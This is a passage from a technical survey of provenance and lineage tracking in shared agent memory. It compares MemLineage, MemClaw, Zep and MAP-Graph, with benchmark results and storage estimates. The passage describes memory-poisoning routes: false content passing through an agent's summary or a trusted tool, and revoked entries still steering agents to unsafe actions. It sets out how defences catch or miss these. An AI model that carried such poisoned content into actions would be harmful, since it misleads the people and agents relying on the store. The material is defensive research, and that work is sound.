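In the refused task, the user stores an instruction directly and the agent carries it out later. The user's entry has no parents because it is original. In the price example, the gate would likewise refuse an order that relied directly on the manager's volume, E2. Exempting every entry with the user's signature would be unsafe, because the summary of the vendor's document also had that signature. *MemLineage* suggests giving the user's original entry an explicit trusted parent or having the user confirm the action again.

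Setting τ to 0 has no downside in the second row only because none of the harmless tasks had a weak untrusted parent. The delivery schedule does have one, the price. With τ at 0, the schedule would be untrusted even if an accurate judge gave the price a weight of 0.1, which removes the advantage of using a judge.

Louck (2026) found a larger drawback to a stricter default in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. The experiment used three language models and a rule modeled on MemLineage, not its original code. In one type of attack, the attacker's content passed through the agent's own summary, and in the other, a trusted tool repeated it. The percentages show how often the harmful action went through and how often the rule allowed legitimate actions.

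| If no strong parent is found | Attack through a summary | Attack through a trusted tool | Legitimate, clear origin | Legitimate, unclear origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the entry | 78% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Refuse the action | 0% | 74% | 100% | 0% |

The stricter default stops every attack through a summary but also refuses every legitimate action whose origin is unclear. The experiment assumes that summarizing removes the link to the source, so the 78% is not an estimate of how often MemLineage would fail. In MemLineage's own scripted test, the link survived.

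Neither default stops the attack through a trusted tool. Suppose agent A sends the supplier's page to a trusted calculator, which returns "12 euros". The price now has a strong link to a trusted tool, so there is no missing parent to detect. Louck proposes that a tool's output inherit the worst label among its inputs. An untrusted value could then support a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirmed it or the user approved the action. This design blocked both attacks and allowed all the legitimate actions in the same test, though Louck also developed the benchmark.

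## Tags in running memory services: MemClaw and Zep

MemClaw and Zep are commercial memory services that agents already use, whereas MemLineage is a research design. Each service keeps parts of the tag described in the first section.

Caura runs MemClaw as a hosted service for teams of agents, and has since renamed the product after the company. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, reports tests of the live service from May 2026. Three of the paper's five authors work at Caura, and it lists this self-evaluation as a limitation.

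### The MemClaw record

In MemClaw, a write consists of an agent, content, a visibility scope, a time and provenance metadata. The stored entry can also have a status, links to entries it replaces, and a triple that states the content as subject, property and value. Agent B's budget might look like this:

| Field | Value for E3 |
|---|---|
| Writing agent | agent B |
| Content | The budget for the part is 12,000 euros |
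| Triple | part, budget, 12,000 euros |
| Visibility | agent B's group, which MemClaw calls a fleet |
| Time | time of writing |
| Status | active |
| Replaces | none |
| Metadata: `derived_from` | E1, E2 |

The reliability of the author field depends on the access key. If agent B has its own key, MemClaw takes the agent's identity from the key and discards any identity in the request header. A caller with a key for the customer's whole account can supply the agent's identity, as in the first example in Caura's *MemClaw Documentation (Full)*.

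The calling program also fills in `derived_from`. In the tests, MemClaw did not work out an entry's parents from what the agent had read.

### Fifty chains, walked backward

To test provenance, Margalit and colleagues had a program write 50 invented incident histories. Each was a chain of four entries: an observation, a hypothesis, a mitigation and a verification. The program put each entry's identifier in the next entry's `derived_from`, then fetched the last entry of each chain and followed the identifiers back to the first.

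All 200 writes succeeded, and the program rebuilt all 50 chains with the right writers. The median time per step was 291 milliseconds, or about 1.2 seconds for a whole chain. With only 50 chains, the 95% confidence interval for the share of complete chains extends down to 92.9%.

Earlier runs had lost chains because MemClaw accepts at most ten writes per second from one customer account. When it rejected a write, the program abandoned the rest of that chain. The final run stayed at eight writes per second. A real agent might continue after a rejected write, and its next entry would then have no parent.

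The test shows that MemClaw stores the links it receives and returns them unchanged, but not that agents would supply the right links. The test program knew every parent because it had planned the chains. Each entry also had only one parent, whereas the budget has two. If agent B's software left out E1, the record would not reveal the omission, as with MemLineage's signed lists.

The walk also started from a known last entry. Someone who discovers the wrong price starts from the first entry and has to find the later ones that derive from it, but none of the five operations used in the tests looks up entries by their parent. A team could read out all its entries and reverse the links itself, or build an index into its own copy of the engine, which Caura (2026) released as open source in May.

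Access rules can also prevent an auditor from completing a trace. The study found that an agent with the default trust level could fetch another fleet's entries by identifier, which MemClaw's rules forbid. Caura fixed this the next day, and all 36 such attempts in a new test failed. The service now returns "not found" to avoid revealing that the entry exists. If agents A and B belonged to different fleets, an auditor who used agent B's key to follow the budget's link to E1 would get the same response.

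### A correction that looks like a duplicate

When two entries give different values for the same subject and property, MemClaw marks the one written first as outdated and links the newer one to it. This took about six seconds in the tests. Both entries stay in the store.

Margalit and colleagues tested this with 200 pairs of conflicting writes. In 90 pairs, MemClaw admitted both writes, and the newer entry replaced the older one every time. But MemClaw had rejected 206 of the 400 writes before it could compare them, because two checks run in an awkward order:

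1. Before saving a write, MemClaw compares its embedding with those of existing entries and refuses it if the two are too similar.
2. After saving it, MemClaw looks for a contradiction with an existing entry.

Suppose E1 contains "The supplier charges 12 euros for the part", and agent A later writes "The supplier charges 21 euros for the part". The sentences differ by one number, so their embeddings are probably very close. The first check may refuse the correction as a duplicate. If it does, the second check never runs, E1 remains active, and the next agent to ask for the price gets 12 euros.

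The 206 rejections don't show how often real corrections would be rejected as duplicates. Most of the rejected writes were exact duplicates, partly because the test program had too few ways of phrasing its facts, and a correction with a new number isn't an exact duplicate. The study doesn't separate the two causes. It proposes checking for contradictions first when a write has a triple, or making the duplicate check less strict for such writes. Meanwhile, an agent's software shouldn't take a "duplicate" reply to mean the store already holds the new value.

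The contradiction check is also limited, because it compares triples only for properties on MemClaw's list of single-valued properties. An early version of the test used "deployment region", which was not on the list, so MemClaw skipped the comparison without a warning. A team would need to confirm that "unit price" is on the list.

A later timestamp also doesn't make an entry more accurate. If agent A misread the page again after the correction and MemClaw accepted the write, the second note of 12 euros would replace the correct price.

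### Zep: facts with links to their source texts

Zep stores messages, documents and data records word for word and calls them episodes. A language model then extracts entities, such as the supplier and the part, and the facts that connect them. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes this design and its open-source core, Graphiti.

Every fact in Zep has a list of episodes. Zep (2026) explains that a single source field would not be enough, because one fact can draw on several sources and match the wording of none. According to Zep's *Episode metadata projection*, a user can look up a fact's episodes or an episode's facts and entities.

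The second lookup is a forward trace of only one step. If agent B gets the price from Zep, writes the budget, and saves the budget back to Zep, it arrives as a new episode. The links Zep describes run from episodes to the facts extracted from them, so they don't connect the price to the budget. As with ProvSQL, agent B's software would have to attach the identifiers itself, for example as metadata.

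Zep can also fail to record a parent during extraction. In the 2025 design, the model receives the four previous messages as context but extracts facts only from the current one. For example, if a user writes "We need valve V-20" and then "It costs 12 euros" in the next message, Zep links the price of V-20 only to the second message, although the valve's name came from the first. If the first message named the wrong valve, looking up the facts linked to it would not return the price. The same can happen with long documents, because Zep loads earlier parts when it processes a new part.

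Rasmussen and colleagues measured how well a model answered questions about past conversations. On LongMemEval, a benchmark with long chat histories, GPT-4o scored 71.2% with Zep and 60.2% with the full history in its prompt. The experiments did not test the links or measure whether the episode lists are complete.

### When a fact held and when Zep recorded it

Zep keeps four timestamps for each fact, two describing the world and two describing the store. In the example below, agent A's note is dated 3 March and reaches Zep on 4 March. The correction, "The part costs 21 euros", is dated 12 March and reaches Zep on 13 March.

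| Time | Meaning | Value for the price of 12 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | when the fact began to hold | 3 March |
| Invalid | when it stopped holding | 12 March |
| Created | when Zep recorded it | 4 March |
| Expired | when Zep recorded that it had ended | 13 March |

The last two times help trace damage. Any agent that looked up the price between 4 and 13 March could have received 12 euros, so the entries those agents wrote are the first to check. A report written on 20 March could still be wrong if its writer took the figure from the budget.

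An agent might also receive the old price after 13 March, because Zep keeps expired facts. In the 2025 design, search results include each fact's valid and invalid dates, and the agent has to interpret them. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories.

The first two times are misleading here because the part never cost 12 euros. The extraction prompt published in 2025 includes an instruction to use a message's date as the start date for any present-tense statement in it. Zep then ends the old fact on the day the new one begins. The record therefore shows a price rise on 12 March instead of a mistake. An auditor who asks for the price on 5 March will get 12 euros, and a budget written that day would look correct.

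This rule works well for facts that really change. *Citation Needed* (Chalef, 2026), a talk by Zep's founder, gives the example of a customer who loves a brand of shoes until a pair falls apart. If the old value came from a misreading, the team also needs to record that it was never true.

### The right source with the wrong content

Zep's *Context Graph overview* states that provenance identifies the source data but doesn't guarantee that either the source or the derived fact is correct. How easily a reviewer can spot an error depends on what the team saved as the episode:

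| What the team sends to Zep | Stored episode | Extracted fact | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's page, which Zep's model misreads | 21 euros | 12 euros | the two disagree |
| Agent A's note, without the page | 12 euros | 12 euros | the two agree, and both are wrong |

The source link is accurate in both rows. The first row is the case from the first section, where a reviewer only has to open the source. In the second, the note supports the fact, but the error happened before anything reached Zep. To find it, the reviewer needs the page that agent A read, which the supplier may have changed since. Saving the page with the note would solve this.

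### What merging does to lineage

People and agents use different names for the same thing, such as "valve V-20" and "the V20 valve". Zep searches for similar names and uses a language model to check whether they refer to the same entity. If the model identifies a match, Zep merges the entities and keeps the episode links of both. Without this step, some facts could no longer be traced to their source.

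A wrong merge mixes the histories of two entities. Suppose V-20 costs 12 euros and V-20B is a different valve that costs 21. Once Zep has merged them, the prices appear to conflict, and Zep may mark the older one as no longer valid although both are right. A trace from the page about V-20B would also lead to the merged entity and to facts about the other valve. Zep's *How Graph Creation Works* warns that such merges are hard to undo and says the service tends to leave doubtful pairs separate. However, the same price can then exist under two names, and somebody who corrects one copy may overlook the other.

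Zep also merges repeated facts, which is riskier in a store that agents write to. When an episode restates a known fact, Zep adds the episode to that fact's list. Suppose agent B's budget contains the line "1,000 units at 12 euros each" and the team saves it in Zep. Zep may then list the budget as a second source for the price, although agent B took the price from agent A's note. According to Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph*, the service deletes a fact only if no other episode is associated with it. If the budget is listed, the wrong price survives when the team deletes agent A's note. The database section described the same problem with a catalogue entry copied from E1, but here ordinary use of the store is enough to cause it.

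A fact's list of episodes even includes those that contradicted it. The fact takes on the metadata of every episode in the list, and a search filtered by source matches the fact if any one of those episodes matches. If a price list tagged "verified" shows that the part costs 21 euros, the old price of 12 euros also gets the "verified" tag. Zep marks the old price as invalid, but a search that filters only by source could still return it.

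Deleting an episode leaves other traces. Zep doesn't rewrite the summaries of entities that other episodes mention, so the part's summary may still contain "12 euros". If someone deletes a false correction, the fact the correction invalidated stays invalid.

### AWS's advice on quarantine

Amazon Web Services has published advice on what to do when an agent stores something false. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* is guidance for customers and presents no measurements. Its main recommendations are:

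- Check each output against its source before saving it, and store the result with the entry.
- If a check finds a fabrication, flag everything the agent wrote in the current session and validate it again before other agents use it.
- Notify the other agents so that they can discard what they may have read.

Flagging a session selects entries by author and time, so it would catch E1 but miss agent B's budget, just as the searches on those fields do in the first section. The notification could prompt agent B to drop the 12 euros from its context, but a budget already in the store would stay there until someone followed the parent links to it. If someone found the error a week later, agent A's current session would no longer include E1.

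The check before saving could have stopped the error at E1, because the supplier's page lists a price of 21 euros. The same check on the budget would probably find nothing wrong, because Agent B's sources were a price of 12 euros and a volume of 1,000 units, which support a budget of 12,000 euros.

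## From ancestry to permission: MAP-Graph

MemClaw and Zep can return an entry's sources, but somebody still has to decide whether the entry is fit to use. MAP-Graph, the August 2026 design that the first section compared with flat tags, automates that decision. It uses an entry's ancestors to control which agents may read it, how high it ranks in a search, and which actions may rely on it.

### What the graph contains

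MAP-Graph builds a new graph for each task. The graph has eight types of node:

| Node type | In the price example |
|---|---|
| User | the purchasing manager |
| Agent | agents A, B and C |
| Tool | the browser that agent A used |
| Resource | the supplier's web page |
| Memory | E1 to E5 |
| Message | a message from agent B to agent C |
| Claim | a sentence that the software extracts from an entry |
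| Action | the purchase order |

Ten types of edge connect them:

| Edges | What they record |
|---|---|
| `derived_from`, `summarized_from` | the inputs of an entry, message or claim |
| `observed_from`, `read_by` | what an agent read |
| `written_by`, `authorized_by` | who wrote, owns or authorized an item |
| `forwarded_to` | who received a message |
| `verified_by`, `invalidated_by` | what confirmed an item, or withdrew it |
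| `used_for_action` | the entries and claims behind an action |

When an agent writes an entry, the software lists every entry the agent has retrieved and every source it can see at that step as parents of the new entry. Under this "everything in view" rule, the delivery schedule gets the price as a parent.

MAP-Graph also stores messages between agents as memories with their own parents. If agent B messages the budget to agent C, MAP-Graph keeps the link to the price, as long as the message passes through the same software. This closes the gap that hid the purchase order in the first section.

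### Who may read a derived entry

Each entry has a scope, the set of agents allowed to read it. A derived entry gets the intersection of its parents' scopes. If all three agents may read the price but only A and B may read the order volume, then only A and B may read the budget. This stops agent B from leaking the volume by writing it into a new entry, but it also prevents agent C from reading the budget it needs for the order.

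If none of the parents has a recorded scope, every agent in the task may read the new entry, much as MemLineage trusts an entry without parents. If the intersection is empty, only the writer may read the entry.

During a search, the permission filter removes every entry the agent may not read before the software ranks the rest, so relevance can't override a restriction. The filter checks each entry's own scope and the sources it refers to directly, but not more distant ancestors. That is enough while permissions stay the same, because the intersection already includes the ancestors' restrictions. But if somebody later withdraws a source, an entry two steps away may still have its old scope.

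*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) uses the same intersection rule but admits an entry only if all its ancestors are still valid when it is read. Derived entries stayed available in all eight small test cases under the intersection rule, and in none under a rule that withheld every derived entry.

### The trust score

MAP-Graph gives each readable entry a trust score between 0 and 1, which is the product of six factors:

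ρ = S · I · F · P · V · A

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| S, source trust | the lowest trust value among the sources in the ancestry, or 0.80 if it contains no source |
| I, path integrity | 1, multiplied by 0.25 if any ancestor is untrusted or poisoned, by 0.45 if any is private, and by 0.15 if any is revoked |
| F, transformation | 1 minus 0.08 for an agent's message, 0.10 for a summary and 0.03 for each step away from the original entry, but at least 0.35 |
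| P, permission | 1 if the agent may read the entry, otherwise 0 |
| V, verification | 1 plus 0.05 for each high-trust ancestor, up to 1.20 |
| A, writer reliability | 0.95 by default |

Suppose the supplier's page has a trust value of 0.5 and the label "untrusted", and an agent summarizes the price note. The summary loses 0.10 + 0.03, so F is 0.87. With no high-trust ancestor, the score is

0.5 × 0.25 × 0.87 × 1 × 1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

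MAP-Graph requires a score of at least 0.30 before an agent may use an entry in an answer, so the summary falls well short. The penalty for an untrusted ancestor applies in full however far back that ancestor is, so the warning doesn't weaken over a chain of summaries the way it did in MemLineage's model of a judge.

Wang and colleagues set all these constants in MAP-Graph by hand, and none of their tests varies them. Small changes could matter. A summary of a fully trusted source scores 1 × 0.87 × 1.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.87, just above the 0.85 required for a high-risk action. Without the 0.05 bonus for its high-trust ancestor, it would score 0.83. The bonus can apply even if the ancestor doesn't confirm anything in the entry. For example, a trusted order volume would raise the budget's score even though it contains no information about the price.

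The default for missing sources is high. If the budget lost its link to the price and had no other recorded source, its score as an agent's message would be 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.70. It would rank as more reliable than a budget with a known source scored at 0.5.

For the final ranking, the software multiplies each entry's trust score by its similarity to the query and returns the five highest-scoring entries. An untrusted entry ranks lower but can still be returned if fewer than five others score higher.

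### The action gate

A search takes place before anyone knows what the agent will do with the results, so MAP-Graph checks the supporting entries again when an agent proposes an action. The required score is 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for other actions of low or medium risk, and 0.85 for high-risk actions. In the rules below, an entry is "affected" if it has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor. The gate applies the first rule that fits:

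1. If the action is high-risk and any supporting entry is affected, block it.
2. If no supporting entry is left, ask for new evidence for a medium-risk action, or ask the user about a high-risk one.
3. If a supporting entry is affected or the agent lacks permission to read it, block the action, remove the restricted content or ask for verification, depending on the risk and the cause.
4. If the highest score among the supporting entries is too low, remove content, ask for verification or ask the user. Otherwise, allow the action.

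If the supplier's page is labeled untrusted and the purchase order counts as high-risk, the first rule blocks the order. Like MemLineage's gate, it would also block a high-risk booking based on the delivery schedule. If the page is labeled trusted, MAP-Graph doesn't detect agent A's misreading, because it doesn't compare the note with the page.

The fourth rule uses the highest score, not the lowest. A reliable order volume could therefore let a poorly sourced price pass the threshold, as long as the price has none of the three labels.

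### After someone revokes a source

When somebody revokes a source, MAP-Graph clears the source's scope and immediately updates the entries that refer to it directly or already list it as an affected ancestor. It finds other descendants when it next calculates their trust scores. At the end of the task, it follows the derivation edges forward, including those to summaries, and marks all remaining descendants. It deletes nothing, so an auditor can still see what the agents used.

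This final step is a forward trace, but it starts from a source. In the price example, the supplier's page is correct and only agent A's note is wrong. Revoking the page would mark the budget, the report and the schedule, as well as any note that correctly gave the price as 21 euros. If agent A instead adds a corrected note, MAP-Graph stores it as a separate entry and leaves the old one unchanged.

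A mark is useful only if the software enforces it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stored revoked policies and their replacements in five memory systems. Graphiti in its default setting, and Mem0 with its usual filter switched off, returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, but filtering out revoked entries before the model read them reduced it to zero.

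### Flat tags compared with ancestry

Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks, made from 270 templates with ten variants each and split equally among office work, software engineering and research. In each task, four agents each act once in a fixed order, and the last one proposes an action that the software only simulates. Every method ran once, using Qwen2.5-7B.

The table shows how many actions forbidden by the benchmark's rules were allowed by MAP-Graph and by the flat-tag control from the first section, which ignores parent records. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

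| Group of 450 tasks | Flat tags | MAP-Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned entries | 164 (36.44%) | 0 |
| Private entries | 92 (20.44%) | 0 |
| Revoked permissions | 177 (39.33%) | 0 |
| Actions of differing risk | 129 (28.67%) | 41 (9.11%) |
| All 2,700 tasks, including 900 harmless ones | 562 (20.81%) | 41 (1.52%) |

The largest differences are in the groups where a restriction has to pass from a source to the entries made from it, as expected if ancestry matters. But poisoned memory can't explain every forbidden action in the poisoned group, because agents with no memory took the forbidden action in 33.56% of those tasks. Either the false content also reached them through the conversation, or the model tended to approve such actions anyway. MAP-Graph's zero rate therefore shows that its gate stopped the actions, not that poisoned entries would have caused them all.

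The other baselines are adaptations of published systems. The MemLineage adaptation has no signatures or log and checks ancestry only before high-risk actions. Its unsafe-action rate was 21.19% overall and 22.22% in the poisoned group, where it did better than flat tags. The original *Collaborative Memory* (2025) has access rules that change over time and can show different agents different versions of an entry. The adaptation mainly sorts entries into private and shared tiers and filters them by permission, so its unsafe-action rate of 26.63% is weak evidence of how the original would perform.

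### Why task success exceeds exact accuracy

MAP-Graph succeeded in 94.96% of tasks but chose exactly the right response in only 72.70%. If the right response is to allow an action, only allowing it counts as success. In all other cases, any cautious response counts, even if the benchmark expected a different one. MAP-Graph's 737 inexact decisions break down as follows:

| Decision | Number | Counts as success? |
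|---|---|---|
| A cautious response, but the wrong one | 601 | yes |
| Stopping an action that it should have allowed | 95 | no |
| Allowing an action that it should have stopped | 41 | no |

The right response was to allow the action in 960 of the 2,700 tasks. A program that blocked every action would therefore succeed in the other 1,740, or 64.4%, close to the 67.30% for a plain shared store. MAP-Graph allowed 90.22% of the actions in the harmless tasks, compared with 88.00% with flat tags, so it did not gain its advantage by blocking nearly everything.

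Neither measure shows how accurately the graph records influence. The benchmark doesn't compare the recorded parents with what the model actually used, and it has no separate score for legitimate actions by agents that had an untrusted but irrelevant entry in view.

### Removing one part at a time

Wang and colleagues also ran the benchmark with parts of MAP-Graph switched off. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows the share of observed unauthorized reads that succeeded.

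| Version | Task success | Exact decisions | Unsafe actions | Forbidden actions, poisoned group | Unauthorized reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.96 | 72.70 | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Smaller exported graph | 94.33 | 71.93 | 1.56 | 0.00 | 0 |
| No action gate | 69.44 | 42.63 | 27.00 | 34.89 | 0 |
| No enforcement of affected ancestry | 70.67 | 43.15 | 25.41 | 32.89 | 0 |
| No trust score | 87.37 | 56.44 | 8.56 | 0.00 | 0 |
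| No permission filter | 96.00 | 78.63 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 100 |
| None of these controls | 67.89 | 41.89 | 27.89 | 29.33 | 100 |

Without the gate, the system still records ancestors and ranks affected entries lower, but it does about as badly on poisoned tasks as flat tags do. A complete record therefore helps little on those tasks unless something blocks the action. The gate also needs the marks from the ancestors, because with only its score thresholds it lets through 32.89% of the forbidden actions.

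The trust score matters less for the group with poisoned entries, where the gate stops every forbidden action even without it. Nearly all the harm from removing the score occurs in the group with actions of differing risk, where about half of the 450 tasks then end in an unsafe action.

Removing the permission filter lets every observed unauthorized read succeed. Yet task success rises by about one point, exact decisions by about six, and only one unsafe action remains in 2,700 tasks. Wang and colleagues explain that the restricted entries give the agents better context, while the gate still stops most forbidden uses. The gate may also work better because it has access to affected entries that the filter would have hidden. But it can't undo the disclosure, so a test of final actions alone would miss the failure.

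The one-point gain in task success from removing the filter is also too small to support a strong conclusion. The version with a smaller exported graph makes decisions by the same rules as the full system, yet its success rate differs by 0.63 points, probably because of variation between runs, and the gain from removing the filter is not much larger than that.

### Size of the graph

The full graph averages 39.74 nodes and 246.78 edges per task. The compressed version keeps mainly sources, memories and actions, and averages 24.66 nodes (38% fewer) and 70.68 edges (71% fewer). Compression affects only the exported record, so the results don't show whether the gate could work from the smaller graph. They also don't show whether an auditor could still answer every question with it.

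### Results with other models

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other small models on 540 of the tasks. The Qwen figures come from the original run.

| Model | Unsafe actions, flat tags | Unsafe actions, MAP-Graph | Exact decisions, flat tags | Exact decisions, MAP-Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.59% | 2.04% | 43.52% | 72.59% |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.30% | 0.19% | 47.96% | 74.81% |
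| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.59% | 1.30% | 65.00% | 80.00% |

The advantage in exact decisions holds for all three models, but the large gap in unsafe actions appears only with Qwen. The counts of tasks with unsafe actions are seven against one with GLM and 14 against seven with Llama. Even with a plain shared store, unsafe actions were rare for these two models, occurring in 3.52% and 6.11% of tasks. With GLM, MAP-Graph also had a lower task success rate than flat tags, at 86.30% against 88.89%.

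MAP-Graph refused all 1,334 unauthorized reads that the test recorded for each model. The flat-tag control also refused 1,334 but allowed another 990. The test didn't record those 990 as attempts under MAP-Graph, so the two systems' percentages have different denominators.

### Supplied labels and short memories

The benchmark provides MAP-Graph with labels for which sources are untrusted, private or revoked, and how risky each action is. The results therefore show what MAP-Graph can do with correct labels, but not how it would perform if someone had to assign them.

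The software also clears its memory after every task, so a note that misleads another agent a week later, as in the tests of FIDES across sessions, can't occur in this benchmark. The tests don't measure how quickly affected ancestry would spread through a store that a team had used for months.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, adds a rule for facts that newer evidence replaces. It marks the old fact as superseded and changes the status of entries that depend on it, but keeps them available for questions about the past. On 300 questions, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 when these changes were not passed on to dependent entries, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the model could see up to five entries at once, so it usually saw the new evidence anyway.

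*PACMI* also supplies the dependency links in its benchmark, and states that a perfect score for finding affected entries only confirms that the software follows those links correctly. Every entry downstream of the replaced fact is supposed to change status, so the test has no entry like the delivery schedule, which a trace could mark by mistake.

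## What tracing costs in storage, time and false marks

The benchmarks for MAP-Graph and PACMI involve only a few entries at a time. A team that uses a shared store for months could accumulate a million entries. How much storage and time it takes to trace them, and how many false marks result, depends on what the system records and when. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | What the system records | When | Smallest unit | Direction | Main error |
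|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProvSQL | a formula over source rows | during the query | table row | both | the trail ends when a model copies a result into text |
| PROV, OpenLineage, PROV-AGENT | inputs and outputs of each step, sometimes exact derivations | during the run | file, column or tool call | both | every input appears to feed every output |
| TaintDroid, BackTracker, Retro | labels on data, or reads and writes by programs | during the run | variable, process or file | forward, backward, forward | missed decisions in TaintDroid, over-marking in the others |
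| FIDES, CaMeL | labels for trust or sources | during the run, with a check before each tool call | tool argument | forward | over-marking when a model reads several inputs together |
| NeuroTaint, counterfactual tests | estimated or tested influence | after the run | tool call or entry | source to action, or back from the harm | false links within a topic, and causes that hide each other |
| MemLineage | signed parents with weights | at each write | entry | backward, or forward if software reverses the links | a missing or weak link removes the warning |
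| MemClaw, Zep | declared parents, or links from facts to source texts | at each write | entry or fact | backward, plus one step forward in Zep | parents that nobody declared |
| MAP-Graph | everything in view, with permissions | at each write, with a check before each action | entry, message or claim | both | over-marking |

Most of these systems do some work at every write, even if nobody needs a trace. NeuroTaint and counterfactual tests postpone the work until someone investigates, but then require model calls or reruns for each suspected problem.

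### Links are small, but prompts are large

The field sizes in *MemLineage* allow a rough storage estimate. This calculation is an illustration, and the number of parents is an assumption.

| Part of the record | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Entry identifier | 16 |
| Hashes of the source and the prompt | 64 |
| Signature | 64 |
| Nonce | 16 |
| Time and trust level | 9 |
| Eight parents, each with a 16-byte identifier and an 8-byte weight | 192 |
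| **Total** | **361** |

The writer's name and the field labels add a little more. A forward trace also needs an index from each parent to its children, which takes another 32 bytes per link if it stores two full identifiers. For a million entries, the totals are:

| Stored item | Per entry | One million entries |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | 361 bytes | 0.36 GB |
| Index for forward traces | 256 bytes | 0.26 GB |
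| Embedding of 1,536 four-byte numbers | 6,144 bytes | 6.1 GB |
| Full prompt of 10,000 tokens, at four bytes each | 40,000 bytes | 40 GB |

Most memory services already store embeddings for search, so the provenance records and the index would add only about 10% to the space those embeddings take. The prompts take 110 times as much space as the provenance records, but without the prompts, an auditor can see that agent B had the price in its context and can't check how the note was worded or rerun the step.

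A store can save much of this space by keeping references to text it already holds. If 9,000 of the 10,000 tokens come from standing instructions and saved entries, only about 4 GB of new text remains. This works only if the store keeps old versions. Otherwise, after an entry is corrected from 12 euros to 21, a reference to it would put 21 into a prompt that originally contained 12.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step rather than each token for an agent that an auditor must be able to examine later. They also recommend putting resources into replay and into clear rules for judging evidence.

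### Compressing the record

Provenance can still take up more space than the data it describes. MiMI, an online protein database, held 270 megabytes of data and 6 gigabytes of provenance, about 22 times as much. In the estimate above, a 100-token entry would contain about 400 bytes of text, so its provenance record would be almost as large.

*Efficient Provenance Storage* (Chapman, Jagadish and Ramanan, 2008) proposed three ways to reduce the space that provenance records take up, one based on factorization and two on inheritance. In tests on MiMI, Karma and PReServ, these methods reduced storage by a factor of up to 20. Users could still query the compressed records, and adding new ones remained efficient.

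When several records share a part, factorization stores that part once. Suppose agent B writes ten entries with the same five parents in view. Separate lists take 10 × 5 × 24 = 1,200 bytes. One shared list takes 120 bytes, and ten 16-byte references to it take 160, for a total of 280. This works well when every parent has a weight of 1. If a judge gives each parent a different weight for each entry, the lists are no longer identical, and the store can share only the identifiers.

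Inheritance lets related items share provenance data. If a team splits a supplier's catalogue into 50 entries, each entry can take its source and date from the catalogue's record and store only what differs.

The store can also replace each 16-byte identifier with a four-byte number inside its own files. Eight parents without weights then take 32 bytes. But signatures and nonces look random and don't repeat, so they hardly compress. A signature also covers the exact bytes of an entry, including its parent list, so the software must restore those bytes before checking the signature.

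Storing only each entry's direct parents saves space, but a trace must then follow the links step by step. *Efficient Provenance Storage over Nested Data Collections* examines the trade-off between storage, update time and query time for direct and full ancestry in workflow data. In a memory where the average entry had 1,000 ancestors, storing the full list of ancestors would take 16 kilobytes per entry, or 16 GB for a million entries. Direct links may be fast enough. *Efficiently Processing Workflow Provenance Queries on SPARK* (2018) reports real-time answers on graphs of up to 500 million nodes and edges, using software that spreads work over many computers. A memory of a million entries with eight parents each would have only nine million nodes and edges.

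### The time that capture adds

Few agent studies from 2025 and 2026 measure the cost of recording provenance. The PROV-AGENT and FIDES papers report no running times. Wang and colleagues left latency out of the MAP-Graph study because their model calls went to shared remote servers, where waiting times would have hidden the cost of the memory software. They report that MAP-Graph used an average of 4,815 tokens per task, compared with 5,008 for a plain shared store, so its tracing didn't lengthen the prompts. These counts don't include the time needed to build and search the graph.

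MemLineage takes 214 microseconds per write, so a million writes would take under four minutes. If each call to its optional judge took half a second, a million calls would take almost six days of model time, although a team could run many at once. With the maximum of 20 parents, the judge would also have to process about 10,000 tokens per write, as much as the whole prompt in the storage estimate.

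A system can calculate trust when an agent writes an entry or when an agent reads it. MemLineage calculates it on writing, and combining the labels of eight parents took one microsecond. MAP-Graph recalculates trust from ancestors during each search, for every entry in the current task. This is manageable because the software clears the memory after each task. With a million entries and 1,000 ancestors each, a single search would look up a billion ancestors. Saved labels avoid these lookups, but they go out of date when someone withdraws a source. The system must then trace forward from that source to find the labels to change.

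### How quickly marks spread

In the six-entry example, over-marking affects only the delivery schedule, but false marks can spread to later entries. A simple model shows how fast, again using illustrative numbers rather than measurements.

Suppose a store holds n entries, of which M carry a mark because they descend from the wrong price. Each new entry draws k existing entries at random as its parents, and a marked parent passes on its mark with probability p. The probability that the new entry gets a mark is

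1 − (1 − pM/n)ᵏ ≈ kpM/n,

where the approximation holds while the marked share M/n is small. On average, each write therefore adds kpM/n marks:

dM/dn = kp · M/n.

If there were M₀ marks when the store held n₀ entries, the solution for a store of N entries is

M(N) = M₀ · (N/n₀)^(kp).

Doubling the store multiplies the marks by 2^(kp). With five parents per entry (k = 5), the marks grow by a factor of 32 if p = 1, as when everything in view counts, and by a factor of 2 if p = 0.2.

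The next table starts with 100 marked entries in a store of 100,000 and uses k = 5. It uses the full formula for the probability because the approximation fails once marks become common. For p = 1, the approximation would give ten million marks in a store of one million entries.

| p | Marks at 200,000 entries | At 400,000 | At 1,000,000 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,100 | 65,000 | 605,000 | 61% |
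| 0.4 | 400 | 1,600 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 140 | 200 | 320 | 0.03% |

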